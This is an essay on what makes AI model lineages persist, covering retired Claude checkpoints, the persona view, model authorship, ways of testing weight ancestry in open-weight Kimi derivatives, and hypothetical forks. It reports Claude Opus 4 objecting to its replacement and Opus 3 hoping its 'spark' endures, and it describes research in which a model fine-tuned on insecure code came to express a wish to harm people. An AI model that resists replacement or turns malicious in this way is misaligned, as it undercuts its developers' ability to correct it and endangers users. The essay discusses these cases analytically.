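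Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of retired models concerns individual checkpoints. A lineage can continue without its old weights, just as the Supreme Court continues without Rehnquist. If Anthropic erased every retired model tomorrow, the current Opus would answer exactly as it does today, and the Opus lineage would still have its history. Keeping the weights allows the same checkpoint to return to service, as GPT-4o's March 2025 checkpoint did after a few days' absence.

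The interviews, too, are with particular models. Anthropic ran a pilot with one it calls Claude Sonnet 3.6, apparently users' nickname for the second snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the interview, the model was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardize the interviews and give more help to users attached to a retiring model, and Anthropic did both.

But the questions are partly about successors, and so were some of the answers. Opus 4 had objected most strongly to replacement by a model that didn't share its values. Opus 3 told its interviewers that it was at peace with retiring but hoped that its "spark" would "endure in some form" and guide future models. Preserving its weights can't fulfill that hope, because later models could still turn out nothing like it. They could also have the "spark" even if the weights were lost.

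One such remark is weak evidence. Anthropic warns that the context of an interview, the model's trust in the company, and its confidence that the interview is genuine can all bias its answers. Just before this reply, the interviewers had told Opus 3 how warmly users had responded to it. People also say this sort of thing in retirement speeches, and a language model is trained on many of those. Even a sincere hope wouldn't show that anything persists. A teacher may hope to live on in her students, and they may turn out as she wished, without her surviving in them.

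### A character instead of a seat

The remark does suggest that what continues may instead be a character, Claude, which successive checkpoints play as successive actors have played James Bond.

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, gives the idea some support. According to the paper, a network first learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, by learning to predict text of all kinds. Post-training then refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. A user of Claude mainly interacts with this Assistant, which is "a very different type of entity" from the network that produces its words.

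Part of the evidence comes from a model that researchers trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. It began to express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. That makes sense if training changes the model's picture of who the Assistant is, since someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably malicious. When the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, the effect disappeared, because the Assistant was then just following instructions.

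Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior this explains, and the network might have aims of its own behind the character. Their account is also about how one network comes to have an Assistant, so it doesn't establish that two networks have the *same* one.

Anthropic takes something like that step in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. It describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It covers many checkpoints at once. The Decoder reports that it applies to the regular public models, such as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but that some specialized models don't fully follow it.

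The character view handles several awkward cases easily. Anthropic can serve fourteen versions of Claude at once, just as many theaters can stage *Hamlet* on the same night. Opus 3 can still be Claude without being current, as an actor who has left the main company can still play the part elsewhere. And unlike a variable embodiment, the character would still exist if Anthropic withdrew every model for a month, as Hamlet does between performances.

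It is much harder to say what would make two checkpoints' characters the same. A shared description isn't enough, because the constitution is public and a competitor could train a model on it. Requiring exact similarity would be too strict, since Anthropic writes that each Claude model "has a unique character."

Claude models probably share a recognizable manner of writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether AI models could identify the author of a single piece of writing. When the author was a model from one of the three largest labs, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Google's Argon could identify the lab almost perfectly. Naming the exact model was harder, and success depended on how long that model had been public. But the test models also attributed the writing of some new open-weight models to Anthropic or OpenAI, perhaps because their developers had trained them on those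 companies' outputs. A manner of writing can therefore spread outside the lineage, and it is only a small part of a model's character.

A more promising criterion combines similarity with history. A later checkpoint would continue Claude's character if it had most of the same central values and habits, and had them because earlier Claude models did. There is such a causal link, since the constitution lists "several Claude models" among its authors and Anthropic uses it to train later models. Opus 3's distinctive character could reach a model with entirely different weights in this way. But similarity comes in degrees, so on this criterion Claude could gradually disappear over ten releases without ending on a particular day.

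Fictional characters also have owners. Ian Fleming's estate commissions new Bond novels, and an imitation it didn't commission doesn't count as part of the series, however good it is. If Anthropic has the same authority over Claude, the character view depends on designation almost as much as the seat view does.

The views still disagree about some cases. If the next Opus were curt and indifferent to honesty, the Opus seat would have a new occupant, but Claude's character would be gone. Protesters who felt that GPT-5 had replaced a friend were judging by character.

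In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi would like Anthropic to promise to always consult "the latest version of Claude Opus" before changing the constitution, and to say so publicly if it overrides the answer. The right to be consulted would belong to a seat, passing from Opus 5.5 to its successor, and the consultation would be about the character that every model in that seat is meant to share.

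### Who wrote Claude's papers?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a mathematics paper with Claude as its author. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an employee had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. The hypothesis is that the relevant points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line. The model's first 650 ideas failed. After some encouragement, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of Claude and proved that at least 67.2% of these points are on the line. The previous best was 41.6%.

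Did Opus 5.5, released the next month, write that paper? A natural comparison is the Supreme Court, whose current members write "we held" about cases the Court decided before they were born.

The Court's practice supports only part of this comparison. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote the Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade*, and Stephen Breyer took his seat in 1994. The ruling still belonged to the Court, but nobody thought Breyer had become the opinion's author. A lineage can be an author because an earlier checkpoint wrote something, just as it can have been on the market since 2023 because an earlier checkpoint was. If Claude is a lasting lineage, Claude wrote the paper even though Opus 5.5 didn't.

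The research version was also unreleased, so it may never have occupied any of the four seats. If so, on the seat view, the public lineage has no better claim to this paper than the Court has to articles a nominee wrote before confirmation, unless Anthropic also has a seat for internal models. The character view avoids this problem, because a character can appear in a rehearsal. Using "Claude" broadly, for any model that Anthropic develops under the name, would avoid it too.

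Three days later Anthropic replaced the paper with a version "revised by Claude" that had a clearer proof and more history. Anthropic doesn't specify which Claude made the revisions, so the byline may cover two checkpoints.

Other cases are similarly vague. Anthropic credited Fable 5.2 with a calculation related to black holes, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) notes that the paper names only an internal Claude research model, with no version. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 11 days. By November, as Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, Fable 5.2 had repeated this in 30 hours. We can describe this as Claude getting faster at something it had done before, or as one model repeating another's achievement.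 A historian crediting a model for the first proof would need the second description.

More precise bylines may become practical. Anthropic has released FlashProve, a tool for proving which model produced an answer, though the company calls it only "intermediate progress" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

The comparison with the Court is weakest on responsibility, because authors also have to answer for their work. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that most academic publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors because such tools can't take responsibility. OpenAI signed a mathematics paper with the company's name instead. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves authorship for humans. A reply to its critics,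 *Quick clarification on authorship*, defends that position as a political statement, not as a consequence of the concept of authorship. Some mathematicians declined to sign the declaration because they would credit an AI system for a valid proof in certain circumstances.

If somebody finds a mistake in Claude's paper next year, a later Claude could probably fix it, but it would have to read the paper first, like anyone else. A new justice also has to read the old opinions but gets a vote on whether to overrule them, whereas a new Claude has no say over the old papers unless Anthropic asks for its help. Anthropic would also have to publish the correction.

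## Open-weight models: many descendants and no single designator

GPT-4o's users couldn't keep it running themselves because OpenAI never published its weights. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, does publish the weights of its main Kimi models, which makes them *open-weight* models. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026, and according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), developers anywhere may download, run and adapt the model.

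Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can fine-tune it, or train it further on their own data. They can also quantize it, storing each weight less precisely to save memory. K3's 2.8 trillion weights, for example, take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each but only 1.4 at four bits. Or they can merge it with a related model, for example by averaging the two sets of weights. They can then publish the result under any name that the license and trademark law allow.

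Moonshot can choose which checkpoint its own service runs as Kimi, but it can't retire K3 as OpenAI retired GPT-4o, because people with their own copies could keep using them even if Moonshot deleted its copy. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, has pages for Kimi K3 under accounts called b0me and DD54, neither of which appears to be Moonshot's.

An open-weight model can have many descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, describes an IBM base model with 146 descendants. Eighteen of them came directly from the base model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization. But Thakur and Khoury (2026) note in *Training Leaves Traces* that people often don't document where an open-weight model came from.

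### Descent of weights and succession under a name

A model's "lineage" can mean the models its weights came from or the earlier models that had its name. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses the first meaning and counts a model as derived from another if somebody made it by training, quantizing or merging the other's weights, but not if the two only share a design or code.

OpenAI and Google rarely disclose whether a new version started from an old one's weights, so the two meanings are hard to separate in their products. The meanings are easier to separate for Kimi and for Composer, a line of programming models from the software company Cursor.

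| Date | Model | Developer | Where its weights came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | New training, about 1 trillion weights |
| Early 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Apparently K2, trained further |
| March 19, 2026 | Composer 2 | Cursor | Kimi K2.5, trained further |
| May 18, 2026 | Composer 2.5 | Cursor | Kimi K2.5 again, trained further |
| July 27, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Almost certainly new training, 2.8 trillion weights |
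| August 2026 | Harvey Tenet | Harvey | Kimi K3, trained further |

Cursor's customers knew the Composer name long before they knew where the model's weights came from. When Cursor released the first Composer, Willison noted that one of its researchers was evasive about whether the model had started from somebody else's open weights. Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 either. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot responded that it was proud to have provided the foundation and that Cursor was using K2.5 under "an authorized commercial partnership."

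According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose K2.5 for its knowledge of code, its ability to keep track of a program's state, and how efficiently it ran. Cursor trained the model further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results.

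According to Cursor, Composer 2.5 started from the same K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, so their weights make them siblings even though Composer 2.5 succeeded Composer 2 under the Composer name.

Here are the possible combinations of name and weights. Each arrow runs from an earlier model to a later one.

| | Same name | Different name |
|---|---|---|
| **Later model inherited the weights** | Kimi K2 → Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 → Composer 2 |
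| **Later model didn't inherit them** | Kimi K2.5 → Kimi K3 | Composer 2.5 → Kimi K3 |

The evidence is weakest for the top left. besthub.dev's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a Cursor chart in which Kimi K2 accounts for 7.5% of the computing behind Composer 2.5, K2.5 for 7.5% and Cursor for 85%. Counting K2 separately makes sense if K2.5 started from K2's weights. In the bottom left, K3 has nearly three times as many weights as K2.5 and a new internal design, so Moonshot could hardly have made it just by continuing to train K2.5.

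Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, is another business that discloses its use of Kimi. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* explains that it adapted K3 using LoRA, a method that normally leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are much smaller tables. Harvey used a "rank" of 64, meaning that B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows. If W had 4,096 rows and columns, it would contain about 16.8 million numbers, and B and A together would contain about 524,000.

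K3 is therefore almost literally a part of Tenet. In Fine's notation, Tenet is a rigid embodiment of K3 and Harvey's addition, ⟨K3, addition/R⟩, where R is the relation of being added together in this way. Tenet completed almost twice as many test tasks as K3 in Harvey's main legal benchmark, but nobody would call it the current Kimi.

Sometimes a model's name and weights come from different places. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on answers written by its own model, R1, and published them under names like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Training one model to imitate another's answers is called *distillation*. These models carry R1's name, but they inherited their weights from Qwen or Llama rather than from R1.

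### Testing for ancestry

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives two reasons why some people need to know where a model's weights came from, even if its developer won't tell them. A license may impose conditions on a model's grandchildren as well as its children. And a prompt designed to make one model misbehave works better on that model's descendants than on unrelated models.

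The most direct tests compare weights. Thakur and Khoury found that training produces some of the same structure even in unrelated networks, so they subtract this shared structure and compare the rest. On small networks and versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The related models included fine-tuned, merged and quantized ones. The test correctly classified distilled models as unrelated, since they imitate another model without inheriting its weights. But it works only on models whose weights have a compatible layout.

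It also treats both models alike, so it can't show which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) finds the order by treating each checkpoint as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. Let P be a parent and A and B two children that different people fine-tuned from it, with a the change from P to A and b the change from P to B. In a space with so many dimensions, two independent changes are usually close to perpendicular, so a · b ≈ 0.

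Seen from A, the direction to the parent is −a and the direction to the sibling is b − a. These overlap, because getting from A to B involves undoing A's own training. If a and b are the same length, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is

(−a) · (b − a) / (|a| |b − a|) ≈ |a|² / (√2 |a|²) ≈ 0.71,

which is an angle of 45 degrees. The three models form a triangle with the parent at the right angle. Real models won't fit this so neatly, but the parent should still have the widest angle.

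Merged models are harder to trace because they have several parents. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* assumes each model has only one, so it can't represent a merge correctly. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of likely ancestors, chosen to include all the true ones with a stated level of confidence. *modelDNA* (2026) tries to break a merge down into its parents' contributions.

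If the weights aren't public, one can compare the models' answers. *TokenPrint* (2026) gives each model 250 fixed questions and lists the words or word fragments the model rates most likely at certain points. The similarity of two lists is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Across 32 models, more closely related models generally had more similar lists. But some models counted as related without having inherited weights, such as the Pythia models, which learned from the same data in the same order but have separate weights. Similar answers are therefore weaker evidence of descent than similar weights.

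Later changes to a model can defeat some of these tests. *Stemma* (2026) warns that tests based on exact wording can fail when somebody changes the model's prompt or adapts the model, so it sorts answers into a limited number of categories. Some developers train a model to give a secret response that identifies it. *CTCC* (2025) found that merging models weakens such marks, and that one mark stopped working even when the marked model made up 80% of the merge. Reordering a network's units, as in Glukhov's argument, would defeat a simple comparison of weights, but *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes newer methods designed to withstand transformations of the weights.

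Even a perfect test would establish only a model's ancestry, not whether it holds the seat. Charles II of England had no legitimate children, so when he died in 1685 his brother James became king. The Duke of Monmouth, Charles's eldest illegitimate son, rebelled and was beheaded. In 2012, a DNA test on one of Monmouth's descendants supported the view that Charles was his father, despite an old rumor about his parentage, but as an illegitimate son Monmouth still had no right to inherit the throne.

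### Two models called Kimi K4

*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, November 2026) reported that Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Suppose Moonshot then closes and nobody takes over its rights to the name. A year later, volunteers in Lisbon and in Nairobi each fine-tune K3.1 Pro, and on the same day both groups publish their models as Kimi K4. Half of Kimi's users switch to the Lisbon model and half to the Nairobi model. Which one is the current Kimi?

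The Lisbon and Nairobi lines can't both be identical to the old Kimi lineage. If they were, they would be identical to each other, but they now have different weights and developers.

Structuralism doesn't favor either K4. The seat's outward relations don't decide between them, because the developer is gone and each K4 has the name and half the users. Both groups can claim to continue realizing the old structure, as Ritchie's 2013 account requires, and in this example Moonshot left no charter of the kind Lasagni would consult.

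A structuralist could decide that the old lineage ended and two new ones began. But if only the Lisbon group had published a K4, most people would probably have accepted it as the next Kimi. On this view, whether Lisbon's model continues Kimi would depend on whether the Nairobi group also published a K4 that day, even though Lisbon's model would be the same either way.

Fine's theory has plenty of objects to offer. Here are four principles that all give Moonshot's checkpoints until the split:

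- F₁ gives Lisbon's models afterwards.
- F₂ gives Nairobi's models afterwards.
- F₃ gives a whole made of both.
- F₄ gives nothing.

All four variable embodiments exist today, and they have had the same manifestation at every moment so far. The theory doesn't determine which one people mean by "Kimi." The same problem arose when the club abolished its treasurer, but in that case one could consult the club's rules.

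Faller (2019), in *How groups persist*, finds it implausible that two groups were in the same place all along before they split. Faller prefers *stage theory*, on which a group is a momentary thing, and statements about its past or future are about other, suitably related stages. Today's Kimi could then have both K4s among its later stages without anything being identical to both. Faller adds that groups really do split, so a theory of groups can't dismiss the problem as merely hypothetical. The objection about location is less serious for lineages, but stage theory explains why "Kimi will be Lisbon's model" and "Kimi will be Nairobi's model" might both seem right before the split.

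Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, represents a history as a set of states and the changes between them, with a record of which later things could continue which earlier ones. Shkrob proves that if two tied candidates could be swapped without changing anything else in this representation, any criterion that uses only the representation must accept both or reject both.

Shkrob's example comes from algebra. x² + 1 can't be factored using only real numbers, but with complex numbers it factors into x − i and x + i. Swapping i and −i everywhere leaves all the algebra correct, so nothing in the algebra makes one of them *the* square root of −1, and mathematicians simply chose one to call i.

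The proof is short because the conclusion nearly follows from what Shkrob means by a structural criterion. The proof applies only when the symmetry is exact, and real groups of volunteers would differ in size, skill and speed. The Lisbon group might have 60% of the users or publish a day earlier. But people would still have to accept that the larger or faster group wins, and the Nairobi volunteers might not.

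Moonshot apparently trained K3 from scratch, and people still accepted it as the next Kimi, so a model doesn't need inherited weights to count as the next Kimi. Ancestry therefore wouldn't break a tie between Nairobi's K4 and Lisbon's, even if Nairobi had trained its K4 from scratch and only Lisbon's descended from a Kimi.

One could instead hold that the old lineage is identical to one of the two lines and that nothing explains which. *Must Objects Which Undergo Fission Cease to Exist?* defends the possibility that an object survives a split as one result rather than the other, against the objection that this would be arbitrary. That may be acceptable for people or embryos, but it is harder to believe about Kimi, because a lineage seems to depend on what people do with models and names, and in this example they treat both lines the same way.

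### The Western Schism

The Catholic Church had a similar problem with the papacy. In April 1378 the cardinals elected Urban VI in Rome while a crowd outside demanded an Italian pope. By September most of them had declared the election invalid, saying they had voted out of fear, and had elected Clement VII, who settled in Avignon. France and Scotland supported Clement, while England and much of Germany supported Urban. When each man died, his own cardinals elected a successor.

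In 1409 a council at Pisa tried to end the dispute over the papacy by deposing both claimants and electing a new pope. Both refused to step down, which left three claimants.

The Council of Constance (1414–1418) succeeded where Pisa had failed. It deposed John XXIII, the claimant from the Pisa line. Gregory XII, the Roman claimant, resigned after the council let him formally summon it. Benedict XIII of the Avignon line refused to resign, but the Spanish kingdoms withdrew their support, and the council deposed him too. In November 1417, cardinals from the different sides and delegates from five "nations" elected Martin V.

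The council ended the schism by removing the claimants and having a single body that nearly everyone accepted choose a new pope. It did this without getting everyone to agree about what had happened in 1378. Benedict went on calling himself pope in a castle on the Spanish coast until he died, but by then few people accepted his claim.

Some splits never end this way. Jorgensen, in *Dissent and Schism in the Early Church*, describes how the murder of Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, led to a leadership crisis in 1844 and at least twelve new groups over roughly the next ten years. The groups had no council that they would all obey. Several of these churches still exist, and each traces its history to the one Smith organized in 1830.

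The two K4 groups might drift apart, or they might agree on a joint foundation to choose future Kimis. That would end their split, as the Council of Constance ended the Church's. A company might also buy the name from Moonshot's creditors, if the creditors turned out to own it. Rights over a name can change hands, as they did when SpaceX acquired the Composer name by completing its purchase of Cursor in August, a deal announced in Cursor (2026).

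### What is the current Kimi in the meantime?

If Moonshot closed and nobody published a K4, Kimi would lose its designator but not immediately its occupant. People would still be running K3.1 Pro and calling it Kimi, much as a committee can stay in office after the body that appointed it has dissolved.

After the split, each half of Kimi's users would think it was using the current model. They would be like Catholics in 1400, who agreed that there was a pope but disagreed about who he was. "None" is therefore still the wrong answer to the question of which model holds the seat. That answer fits a vacancy that everyone recognizes, such as the period between a pope's death and the next election.

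"Several" would be right if users accepted both K4s as versions of Kimi, as Google's customers accept several versions of Flash. That could easily happen, because people who share open models are used to variants. But "several" doesn't fit a case where two groups each insist the other's model is an imitation.

While that dispute lasts, the best answer is that Kimi's current manifestation is indeterminate, though not every statement about Kimi is. If both K4s can read a million tokens at once, then "Kimi can read a million tokens at once" is true whichever one is Kimi. But if only Lisbon's model is good at Portuguese, "Kimi is good at Portuguese" is neither clearly true nor clearly false.

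If groups in Lisbon and Nairobi developed Kimi separately for long enough, people would start to specify Lisbon Kimi or Nairobi Kimi, as they now specify which Mormon church they mean. There would then be two lineages with a shared past, each with a definite current model.

Or one side might win, and later historians might write as if it had been the real Kimi all along. The Church's modern list of popes includes the Roman line and leaves out the claimants from Avignon and Pisa, which is why Angelo Roncalli could call himself John XXIII in 1958. But the numbering isn't consistent, because Rodrigo Borgia became Alexander VI in 1492 even though the list also leaves out Alexander V, who was elected at Pisa.
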